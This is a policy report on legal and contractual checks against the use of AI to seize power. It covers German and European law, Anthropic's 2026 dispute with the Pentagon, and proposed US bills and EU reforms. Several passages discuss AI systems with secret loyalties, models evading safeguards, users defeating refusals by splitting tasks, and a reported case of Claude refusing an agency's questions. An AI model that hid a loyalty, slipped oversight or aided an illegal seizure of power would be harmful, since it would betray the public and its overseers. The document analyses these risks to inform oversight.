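### Parliamentary control in Germany

Germany's constitution lets the armed forces act at home only where it expressly permits this. They may help the police fight organised, armed insurgents if the democratic order is in imminent danger and the police cannot cope. They must stop if either chamber of parliament demands it, a power that the US Insurrection Act does not give Congress.

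The German government needs the Bundestag's consent for armed missions abroad, normally in advance. The Constitutional Court established this in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out what the government's request must include, such as the area, the duration and the maximum number of soldiers. That law defines an armed mission by whether soldiers take part. Soldiers who flew drones from a base in Germany would presumably count, but a government might claim that a fully autonomous fleet did not need a vote.

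Parliament also controls military spending. The defence ministry has long had to submit contracts worth more than €25 million to the Bundestag's budget committee, which can delay a weapon for years. In December 2020, the Social Democrats, then the junior partner in the government, refused to back arming the military's Heron TP drones. The committee released the money only in April 2022, after Russia had invaded Ukraine. The committee could use the same power to ask whose orders a robot would follow before the army buys any.

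German soldiers have stronger grounds for refusal than American ones. They need not obey an order that has no official purpose, and they must not obey one that would make them commit a crime. They can also write directly to a parliamentary commissioner without going through their superiors. In 2003, Major Florian Pfaff refused to keep working on military software because he feared it would support the invasion of Iraq. A military court demoted him, but the Federal Administrative Court overturned the demotion in 2005 and upheld his freedom of conscience. The case matters for AI because Pfaff's job was far removed from firing weapons, as many of the human jobs remaining in an automated military would be.

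Most of these controls depend on a working parliament. A chancellor could keep lawmakers out of the chamber, roughly as Yoon attempted, and so prevent them from voting to send the troops back to barracks. Control over purchases avoids this problem because it applies years earlier, but a chancellor's own majority usually approves what the ministry wants.

### The European Convention on Human Rights

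The European Convention on Human Rights binds Germany and 45 other states, and it has no general exclusion for armed forces or national security. Governments may limit some rights, such as privacy and assembly, to protect national security, but they must show that the limit has a basis in law and is necessary in a democratic society. The European Court of Human Rights decides whether they have done so. The AI Act, by contrast, does not apply to a system with a genuine national-security purpose, so a government does not have to show under the Act that using the system is necessary.

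The European Convention on Human Rights can apply to decisions made well before anyone fires. In 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the IRA in Gibraltar because they believed, wrongly, that the three were about to detonate a bomb. In *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but found by ten votes to nine that the authorities had planned and controlled the operation badly enough to violate the right to life. In *Güleç v. Turkey* (1998), the Court criticised Turkey for sending gendarmes to a demonstration without truncheons, shields, water cannon or tear gas, so that they fired a powerful weapon instead. A lawyer could use both cases against a government that deployed armed robots near protesters without testing them or leaving commanders a less forceful option.

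In *Szabó and Vissy v. Hungary* (2016), the Court also found that Hungary had breached the right to privacy by letting a minister authorise secret surveillance without adequate independent control. Hungary had still not corrected the law five years later, when a list of possible targets of Pegasus spyware became public.

Enforcement is the Convention's main weakness, and emergencies make it worse. A state can suspend some rights in a war or a public emergency that threatens the life of the nation, though only as far as the situation strictly requires. Turkey did so after the failed coup of 2016. In 2020, the Court ruled that Turkey had detained the opposition leader Selahattin Demirtaş to stifle pluralism and must release him, but Turkey kept him in prison for years afterwards. The Court also usually hears a case only after it has gone through the national courts. The Convention does not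 require a supplier to examine an AI system before an army buys it.

### Military rules or a civilian law?

Some people who work on military AI prefer internal rules to a civilian law. They can point out that weapons officials know how commanders will use a system and have the clearance to see it. Internal rules can also give designers a workable procedure. The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapons through review. Advocates told Breaking Defense that these additions made the policy more helpful without imposing major new limits.

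Military enforcement can also be stronger than civilian enforcement. A commander can ground a drone fleet at once, and a court-martial can imprison an officer who misuses it. The EU's AI Office can fine a developer, but it has no power to arrest an officer. Defenders of the military exclusions are probably right that military discipline would deal with an accident, a careless contractor or a plot among junior officers better than a company's published safety framework would.

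However, commanders enforce discipline on their subordinates, so it offers much less protection when the order comes from the top. Military lawyers are the people most likely to tell a commander that an order is illegal. In February 2025, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed the senior uniformed lawyers of the army and air force and said he did not want lawyers who would be roadblocks to the commander-in-chief's orders.

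Critics add that governments wrote these rules with accidents and harm to civilians in mind. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) argues that no binding standards cover how armed forces design, validate or deploy AI. Its list of risks consists of undetected failures, opaque decisions, arms races and pressure on researchers. The list does not include a leader using a reliable weapon against his own legislature, so rules based on it would still not address that danger.

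The other complaint is that the executive can change its own rules. Trump needed only his signature to replace NSM-25, and NSPM-11 gives nobody a right to sue if an agency ignores it. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed. Two U.S. senators have introduced the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* to write the review of autonomous weapons into statute, so that a president could not withdraw it alone.

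Congress still has some control over the planned Autonomous Warfare Command, which would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters by October 2027. National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the president can create the command himself if he notifies Congress within 60 days, but that special budget and purchasing powers may need legislation. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that if Congress does not pass that legislation, officials expect the defense secretary to "delegate available authorities as necessary". The Pentagon plans to propose the first commander to Trump by 7 January 2027. The Senate must confirm the commander, and senators could use the hearing to ask how the command's machines would respond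 to an illegal order.

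## Can AI developers' contract terms prevent misuse by a government?

A president can unilaterally replace the executive's own rules on military AI, but a supplier can still refuse to sign a contract. In early 2026, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for two purposes. The government then tried to shut the company out of federal work, and the two sides are still in court.

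### The two uses Anthropic refused

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. From March 2025, the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national-security customers, through other companies' platforms. The usage policy for this work was looser than the one for ordinary customers, and by January 2026 it allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

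The Pentagon did not treat these limits as a security problem at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

The disagreement began that autumn, when the two sides discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil portal. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

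Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two refusals in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He argued that surveillance law has not kept up with AI. The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

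He objected to fully autonomous weapons mainly because current models are too unreliable to choose and attack targets without a human. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and offered to work with the Pentagon on making them more reliable. He also wanted proper oversight. A company that relied only on the reliability argument, however, might drop its restriction once the models improved, when they would also be more useful to someone planning a coup.

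### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses.

Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might compromise military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, since one implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the other that it was essential to it.

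Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, though agencies such as the Pentagon had up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred a company that sold boots to the army from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military, such as answering customers' emails.

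Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations assign that risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence. Michael called the company "hostile" in the memo. On 4 March, he emailed Amodei about a new contract, writing "we are very close here".

### Two lawsuits, two results

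Hegseth had issued the two designations under different statutes, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts on 9 March. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* cover the early rulings, which conflicted.

| Date in 2026 | Court | Ruling |
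|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court in San Francisco | Blocks Hegseth's ban and the first designation while the case continues |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit) | Refuses to suspend the second designation, but speeds up the case |
| 27 August | Federal district court in San Francisco | Rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |

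In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. The statute at issue in her court concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a military system. The government first argued that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not do this, the government argued instead that the company might supply a poisoned update.

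Lin found nothing to support a real fear of sabotage, and noted that officials had continued to discuss working with Anthropic on its newer Mythos model. She also found no law that let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. But she accepted that the Pentagon could stop buying Claude at any time.

The D.C. Circuit was interpreting a broader statute, which covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, might manipulate a product, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore did not need to find that Anthropic meant any harm. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national-security work that the Pentagon considered authorised, according to myMotherLode's *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic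 a supply chain risk*. The majority also decided that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy.

Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) describes the two incidents that the majority relied on. In the first, Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency. In the second, Anthropic asserted that a possible military operation would violate its terms. Lin had found both incidents much less worrying. The agency in the first, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. In the second, an unnamed executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but Amodei then told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection.

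Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented from the September ruling because she thought the broader statute also required malicious intent. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), and the court is not known to have decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to grant the rehearing, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

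For now, the Pentagon can bar Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work for the department, but other federal agencies can still use Claude. Michael defended the designation again on 20 November. According to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he told CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out "battlefield management applications" and weapons development. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two Lin described.

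### Should a company have a veto?

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". The Pentagon's supporters argue that if Congress has allowed the armed forces to do something, a software company should not be able to forbid it in its terms of service. Unlike the president and Congress, Amodei was not elected. Another company might choose different limits, and voters could not remove either company's executives.

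The Pentagon also has a practical argument. A commander who relies on a model needs to know that it will work, because soldiers could die if it refuses a task mid-operation. Michael claimed that Anthropic's leaders said in a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits, and no army would want to depend on such a call. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, Thayer (2026) likewise objects to a supplier of critical technology keeping control over lawful military uses, though he accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business.

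Anthropic agrees that operational decisions belong to the military, and says its two limits concern broad categories of use. A developer also has good reason to warn customers about jobs its product cannot do safely. Refusing to sell a product does not stop the customer from getting it elsewhere, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

This is a good answer as long as other suppliers have comparable models. If one company were far ahead, its refusal could limit what the armed forces could do. Claude does not seem to have been easy to replace immediately. Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports that the military used it to support operations in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed.

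The argument from democracy is strongest when an elected government is acting within the law and can still lose office. It does not justify a president using AI to close Congress. A contract that permits "any lawful use" does not permit that either, but the government's own lawyers are the first to interpret "lawful", which is also a problem in the frontier laws.

A private veto could also help a company's own leaders seize power. If they could secretly switch off an army's AI, they might do so to stop a president's self-coup, or to disable loyal units while their allies took over. Written limits that both sides accept in advance are therefore safer than giving a chief executive the power to approve individual operations. Limits set by Congress would have more democratic authority than either, and some senators have proposed such limits since the dispute began.

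### What other developers accepted

The Pentagon now uses models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Hegseth's January order applied to all of the Pentagon's AI contracts, so these companies have presumably accepted the "any lawful use" clause. It is unclear from the clause alone whether any of them kept separate limits on surveillance or weapons.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. The two parties said it included a "safety layer". In an internal memo that leaked a few days later, Amodei called this "safety theater" and accused them of lying about it. Amodei was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract, and Anthropic later apologised for the memo.

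A safety layer could still be more useful than a promise from the customer, because software can refuse a request without the developer knowing about it. But outsiders can judge it only if they know what it blocks, who can turn it off and whether anyone independent tests it on the military's own network. A contract that allowed every lawful use and also promised technical safeguards would need a rule for when a safeguard blocks a lawful use.

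According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, staff from OpenAI and Google filed a brief in a personal capacity supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. Employees have influenced a military contract before. In 2018, thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes the Anthropic dispute as a return to the tensions over Maven.

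### Would the terms stop a seizure of power?

Contract terms can apply where the AI laws do not. Anthropic's restrictions covered the Pentagon's use of Claude on classified networks whether or not that use was lawful. But a federal contract can also remove legal protections by overriding parts of California's SB 53 that conflict with it.

Anthropic's two restrictions would affect only some of the ways a government could use AI to seize power. The ban on mass surveillance would have hindered monitoring of a whole opposition movement, but it might not have covered a search for a few people, such as the 14 on the list in Seoul. The ban on lethal autonomous warfare might not have covered unarmed robots that blocked the doors of a parliament, or armed ones that waited for a human to approve each shot. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, and neither ban would have stopped a president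 from replacing officials with AI.

Enforcement is a bigger weakness. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described the limits on military use as "purely contractual". Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts or enforce the limits technically. Claude Gov gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitoring software cannot block anything. The company would probably learn of a breach only from a leak, a contractor or the Pentagon itself.

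Even if Anthropic found out about misuse in time, it could not switch off a model it had already delivered. It could sue, or refuse to supply the next model. Losing access to better models might worry a government that planned to stay in power for years, but would make no difference to a self-coup completed overnight. The facts that helped Anthropic show it could not sabotage an operation also mean it could do little to stop an illegal one.

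A developer could instead train a model to refuse certain tasks. It would still refuse them after moving to a closed network, so the company would not need to watch what the customer did. But a user could get around the refusals by describing a task misleadingly or splitting it into harmless-looking steps. The Pentagon and its cloud providers also test each new Claude model before approving it, and could reject one that refused too much.

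The September ruling makes this kind of safeguard riskier for suppliers. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, but the court thought it enough that the company trained the model and could supply updates. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* warns that the government may be able to use the statute against other American companies whose restrictions conflict with its aims. A developer that trains its model to refuse illegal orders could face the same designation if officials disagree about which orders are illegal.

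Few suppliers could afford such a dispute with the government. Anthropic told the California court that the government's measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. It had enough other customers to keep fighting, and it listed its shares in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A start-up that sold only to the military would probably have to give in or close. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* reports the company's warning that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands.

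A supplier may also drop its restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its own during the negotiations, and a new chief executive could give up the remaining two without asking anyone outside the company. Even if Anthropic keeps those two, the Pentagon can use another developer's model for the same work. Refusals would delay a government most if all the leading developers refused the same uses, but Hegseth's contract policy makes a common position harder to maintain.

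Anthropic's refusal showed Congress and voters in February 2026 that the Pentagon would not accept a contractual ban on using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans. This gave lawmakers a reason to ask about such surveillance while they could still change the law, although it does not prove that the Pentagon planned any.

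## Which changes to the law have been proposed, and would they work?

Members of Congress introduced at least seven bills on military AI in 2026 after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic became public, but none had become law by early December. Other proposals would narrow the EU's military exclusion, require government AI to refuse illegal orders, or let more outsiders inspect secret programmes.

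AI could help someone seize power in six ways: through automated forces, surveillance of opponents, policing, cyber operations, automation of the civil service, and AI systems with secret loyalties. A reform that addresses any of these helps only if someone can enforce it when a president or prime minister is breaking the law. It must also work on systems the public cannot see and leave the armed forces able to fight.

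### Bills to limit the US military

Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, introduced the *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* in the U.S. Senate in March. It would forbid the Defense Department to use AI to:

- launch or detonate a nuclear weapon;
- monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis";
- kill people with autonomous weapons "without appropriate levels of human judgment and supervision".

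The surveillance ban would be the most useful against a government that wanted to watch its opponents. It has no waiver and applies to data from any source, so it would cover the records that agencies now buy without a warrant. It would bind the National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, but not the FBI, so a president could assign the surveillance to the FBI instead.

The ban on autonomous killing is weaker because the defense secretary could waive it for up to a year at a time. The secretary would have to certify that extraordinary circumstances required the waiver and that the weapon made no more mistakes than trained people. But the bill defines a mistake as a result "inconsistent with commander intent", so a robot that reliably carried out an illegal order would meet that standard. The secretary would have five days to tell Congress about the waiver, which is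 much longer than President Yoon's self-coup lasted.

Slotkin's bill would also tie other uses of AI in autonomous weapons to the January 2023 version of Directive 3000.09, so a president could not loosen those rules just by rewriting the directive.

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, proposed the *HALO Act of 2026* (Human Authority in Lethal Operations) in June. It would give final control over the force that an AI-enabled weapon uses to one commander, who must be the highest-ranking commissioned officer in the weapon's chain of command. A president is a civilian and could not fill this role, so a fleet of robots that took orders only from him would break the law. In this respect, the bill comes close to banning singular loyalty.

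One officer is a weak check, though. A president can replace a commander who refuses, and would probably argue that Congress cannot give a subordinate the last word, because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. The bill is also unclear about illegal orders. It bans any use of military AI that violates the Constitution or federal law, but its design rules only require a weapon to seek the commander's review before "taking actions contravening applicable law". They do not require the weapon to refuse if the commander approves.

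Schiff's proposal would also stop the Pentagon from using AI to infer people's political identity or, in most cases, to track someone's location in the United States without an individual court order. If the Pentagon shared such a system or its results with the FBI, the FBI would have to follow the same rules. This would partly close the gap in Slotkin's bill, but the FBI could still buy its own system.

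An exclusion in the HALO Act could undo much of this. The bans would not apply to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms or autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". Software that reads a politician's messages is not a weapon, so the government could argue that the surveillance bans do not cover it. A court might reject that argument because it would leave those bans with almost no effect. The exclusion for unarmed platforms is much clearer and would cover unarmed robots that blocked the doors of Congress.

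Kirsten Gillibrand, a New York Democrat, introduced the Secure and Accountable Military AI Act on 2 June. According to MeriTalk, it would restrict the use of AI in nuclear operations, domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and require senior Pentagon officials to approve certain "high-consequence actions". The approval requirement could stop a colonel from starting a coup, but it might not stop a president, who appoints those officials.

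A House bill from two Democrats and a Republican would preserve some of the human jobs that a coup plotter might want to automate. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that, for the first five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI. The armed forces would therefore have to keep some human analysts, any of whom might refuse to help with a coup. The bill's other main rule is looser because it requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of AI weapons, and one person watching a screen might count as oversight.

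In October, Gillibrand and Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, proposed a bill aimed at the Pentagon's suppliers. It would apply to companies with AI contracts worth $100 million or more (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). They would have to tell the Pentagon who has access to their models' weights and training, report sabotage or any model that evaded its safeguards, and confirm this information at least every 90 days. They would have 72 hours to report national-security incidents, such as the theft of weights, and seven days to report serious vulnerabilities.

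The Banks–Gillibrand bill would help most against a secret loyalty, because the reports it requires from companies might expose a spy or a dishonest engineer. Secrecy is less of a problem for these reports, since the Pentagon can receive classified details. A chief executive involved in the plot could still lie, at the risk of prosecution. If the president had arranged the loyalty with the company, the reports would go to his own defense secretary, so the bill would be stronger if Congress received them too. The $100 million threshold might also exclude a small company that builds robots.

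### The defence authorisation act for 2027

Congress passes a defence authorisation act almost every year to set military policy and approve spending levels. Lawmakers often attach bills that might never pass alone. Slotkin told NOTUS that she expected her bill to be in the Senate's draft of the act (*Lawmakers Move to Draw Red Lines Around the Pentagon’s Use of AI*).

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished that draft on 10 June. In *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Liang (2026) reports that the draft largely follows a different bill, by the Democrats Chris Coons and Jack Reed. It bans AI from deciding to launch a nuclear weapon. It also requires autonomous weapons to keep records of how they chose targets and to let people intervene or shut them down, and it writes the Pentagon's existing review process into law. But its protections against domestic surveillance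 are less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills, so it does least about a route to a coup that current AI already makes easier.

The draft also relies on a Pentagon testing office to check that weapons work as expected, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. It would require the department to update its own directive and consider many of the issues in the Senate draft. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*).

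As of early December, none of the proposed limits had become law. Negotiators were still working on a final text, and party leaders were reportedly considering combining it with a government funding bill (Common Dreams, *House Progressives Renew Push to Strip US-Israeli Military Integration From NDAA*). Democrats are due to take control of both chambers in January (Legal 500, *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook*, 2026), so lawmakers could try again with more support. A president can veto an act that limits him, but Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber, as it did when Trump vetoed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2021.

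Neither Slotkin's bill nor Schiff's creates penalties or a right to sue, but a statute would be harder for a president to disregard than a memorandum. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote that a president's power is weakest when he acts against the will of Congress. Truman gave the mills back, but only after holding them for eight weeks. A court probably could not act fast enough to stop a self-coup, and a president who closes Congress may not obey a court either.

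A statute could do more good before a crisis, because contractors could cite it when refusing to build a prohibited system, and officers when refusing to use one. Schiff's bill would also give people on classified projects ways to report concerns, which the frontier laws do not. However, it would withdraw confidentiality in cases of "significant misconduct, including violations of law", and it is unclear whether someone who reported a crime would lose confidentiality.

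Most of these limits should not hamper the military much, since the Senate draft largely repeats Pentagon policy. OpenAI says its contracts with the Pentagon already forbid mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The company also supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. If OpenAI describes its contracts accurately, the Pentagon can operate under such limits.

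The HALO Act would reduce military effectiveness more. An unmanned weapon that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets that a human had already selected. Enemies routinely jam radio links, and autonomy is most useful when they do. Schiff's bill exempts some defences against incoming missiles and drones, but an attacking drone that lost contact would have to stop looking for new targets. Congress could limit the military drawbacks by applying the strictest rules only inside the United States, where a self-coup would take place.

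### The FRONTIER Act

Congress is also considering a national law for AI developers. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as the frontier laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

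The original bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. This could make it harder for California, New York or Illinois to delete the exclusion for lawful federal activity, because developers would then have to assess more risks, which a court might consider a new obligation. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker from Utah, objects that what appears to be the same bill would block state rules for three years, which he calls "a lifetime in AI".

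On 19 November, Trahan proposed instead that the federal law leave in force state laws that protect people more than it does and override weaker ones. States could then narrow their own exclusions even if Congress kept one.

It is not yet clear whether Congress will. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes clauses that preserve other laws, including those protecting minors, but mentions no such clause for defence or national security. Trahan had not released the full text of her rewrite by the end of November, and its definition of risk could still leave out federal activity.

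Congress would have less excuse than the states for such an exclusion. A state has to worry that a court will stop it from interfering with the federal government, but Congress can regulate both the Pentagon and its suppliers. It could require developers to test the version of a model they sell to the military for secret loyalties or dangerous cyber capabilities, and have inspectors with security clearance read the results. This would have little downside for the armed forces beyond some delay.

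Enforcement would be the main difficulty. If federal agencies enforced the act, the president's appointees would decide whether to investigate a company that was helping him. The president cannot dismiss state attorneys general, who enforce the state laws. A federal law that replaced those laws could therefore cover more military risks and still be less useful in a self-coup.

### Narrowing the EU exclusion

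Lawmakers could narrow the exclusion in Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act in two main ways. They could remove national security from it, as ECNL proposed while the Act was a draft. Or they could leave national security in but add a necessity test, so that a government could set aside a particular duty only if complying with it would endanger security.

If the national-security exclusion were removed, the Act would apply to an intelligence agency that used AI to search an opposition leader's messages, as it does to the police. Under a necessity test instead, the agency could probably keep the system out of a public register, because spies could learn from the register. It would have more trouble explaining why national security required it to skip testing the system for errors or to keep no record of who had used it.

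Like full repeal, either change would help mainly with surveillance and policing and would do little about automated forces. Neither change would affect the replacement of civil servants with AI, because the exclusion does not cover ordinary administration.

A necessity test also needs someone to apply it. If the agency decided for itself whether it met the test, the test would add little to the present exclusion. A national court or regulator with security clearance could ask for evidence, although a government that had already filled the courts with allies would usually win. The European Commission could sue the government in the Court of Justice, but that can take years.

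Any harm to security should be modest, because police already work under similar rules with special provisions for secrecy and emergencies. Governments may still refuse. Amending the Act requires a qualified majority in the Council, and four or more states with over 35 per cent of the EU's population can block it. France and the eight states that backed its position on the exclusion in 2022 have more than 40 per cent. Some of them, including Hungary, have changed government since then, but critics of the exclusion would have to win over several.

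### AI that refuses illegal orders

Other reformers would change the AI itself. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter, concerns AI agents, meaning systems that can carry out tasks on a computer as well as a human expert. It argues that agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. Under this proposal, the law would place duties directly on the agents, and developers would have to design them to refuse illegal actions even when a superior insisted.

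The proposal for law-following AI could affect more routes to a coup than any of the bills. A law-following system might refuse to fire on a crowd, to hack an electoral commission or to draw up a list of judges to arrest. If AI replaced civil servants, it could still object to some of the orders they would have objected to. The proposal would do much less about a model with a secret loyalty, because whoever inserted the loyalty could also train the model to ignore the law when it mattered.

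One objection is that someone has to decide which interpretation of the law an AI system follows, since lawyers disagree about statutes and judges overrule one another. Whoever decided this for every government system would have enormous power, and a president would want his own lawyers to do it.

O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that current models can already read and reason about laws written in ordinary language, so nobody needs to translate the law into computer code, which earlier scholars assumed was necessary. They would start with core parts of constitutional and criminal law, where many violations are clear. They accept that their proposal leaves important questions open.

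This reply answers the technical part of the objection well, but not the political part. Two courts disagreed within hours about President Trump's control of the California National Guard. A law-following robot would have had to choose one of their rulings or follow the president's lawyers. A robot that followed the executive's legal advice could help with a self-coup while appearing to obey the law.

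Lawmakers could avoid some of this difficulty by writing a short list of things that military AI must never do at home, such as keeping legislators out of their chamber or detaining judges. In doubtful cases, the system could stop and leave the task to people. It would not have to resolve the legal dispute, and the president would again need human soldiers, any of whom might refuse.

A model trained to refuse certain requests still refuses them on a classified network, but a defence ministry with access to the weights could retrain it to comply. The law would have to forbid such retraining, and someone would have to test the version of the model in use. Suppliers would also need legal protection from the kind of designation that Anthropic received. A statute that required certain refusals would make it harder to call those refusals sabotage.

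The military disadvantage of letting an AI system refuse orders depends on how much it may refuse. If it had a general duty to judge every order, an enemy could try to stop a weapon by feeding it false evidence that its target was a hospital, which could get soldiers killed. A short list of acts that the system must refuse to carry out at home would rarely affect a war abroad.

### Rules for buying and controlling military AI

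Forethought recommends rules that would bar government AI from serving partisan interests, require the armed forces to buy AI from several providers, and prevent any one person from directing enough military AI to stage a coup. It also wants independent checks of AI systems for secret loyalties, and more technical expertise in legislatures as well as in the executive.

Limiting how much one person controls addresses singular loyalty most directly. A government might, for example, require two commanders in separate chains of command to approve any use of armed robots in the capital. But both chains end with the president, so this would constrain him only if one approval had to come from someone he could not command, such as an official chosen by the legislature. The software would also have to enforce the limit, or the president could tell one commander to ignore it.

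Buying AI systems from several providers, as the Pentagon already does, guards against a secret loyalty in one company's systems but not against a president who demands obedience from every provider.

Checks for secret loyalties are easier to fit into existing law. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 already requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones. Congress could add a requirement to check the training data and internal activity of the version the military receives for secret loyalties.

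Armies that organise themselves to prevent coups may fight worse. In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), the political scientist Caitlin Talmadge argues that rulers who fear their officers promote them for loyalty, limit their training and stop units from coordinating, all of which weakens their armies in battle. Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these controls during Iraq's war with Iran, and the units affected performed better. Splitting up control of AI could cause similar problems if a commander needed several permissions to coordinate drones under fire. The problems would be much smaller if the rule applied only to operations at home. Testing AI systems for hidden loyalties could even make an army more effective, because the tests could also detect loyalties planted by a foreign spy.

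### Oversight by people with security clearance

Legislators, judges and inspectors with security clearance could in principle examine all six routes, since nobody would have to publish anything. But they have often struggled to use such access.

Forethought recommends giving legislatures their own technical experts, which would help, provided the experts also had clearance. In 2003, the Bush administration told a few senior members of Congress about a secret surveillance programme. One of them, Senator Jay Rockefeller, wrote to the vice president that he felt unable to evaluate it because he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not consult anyone who was. A senator briefed in secret on a military AI model would have the same problem without such experts.

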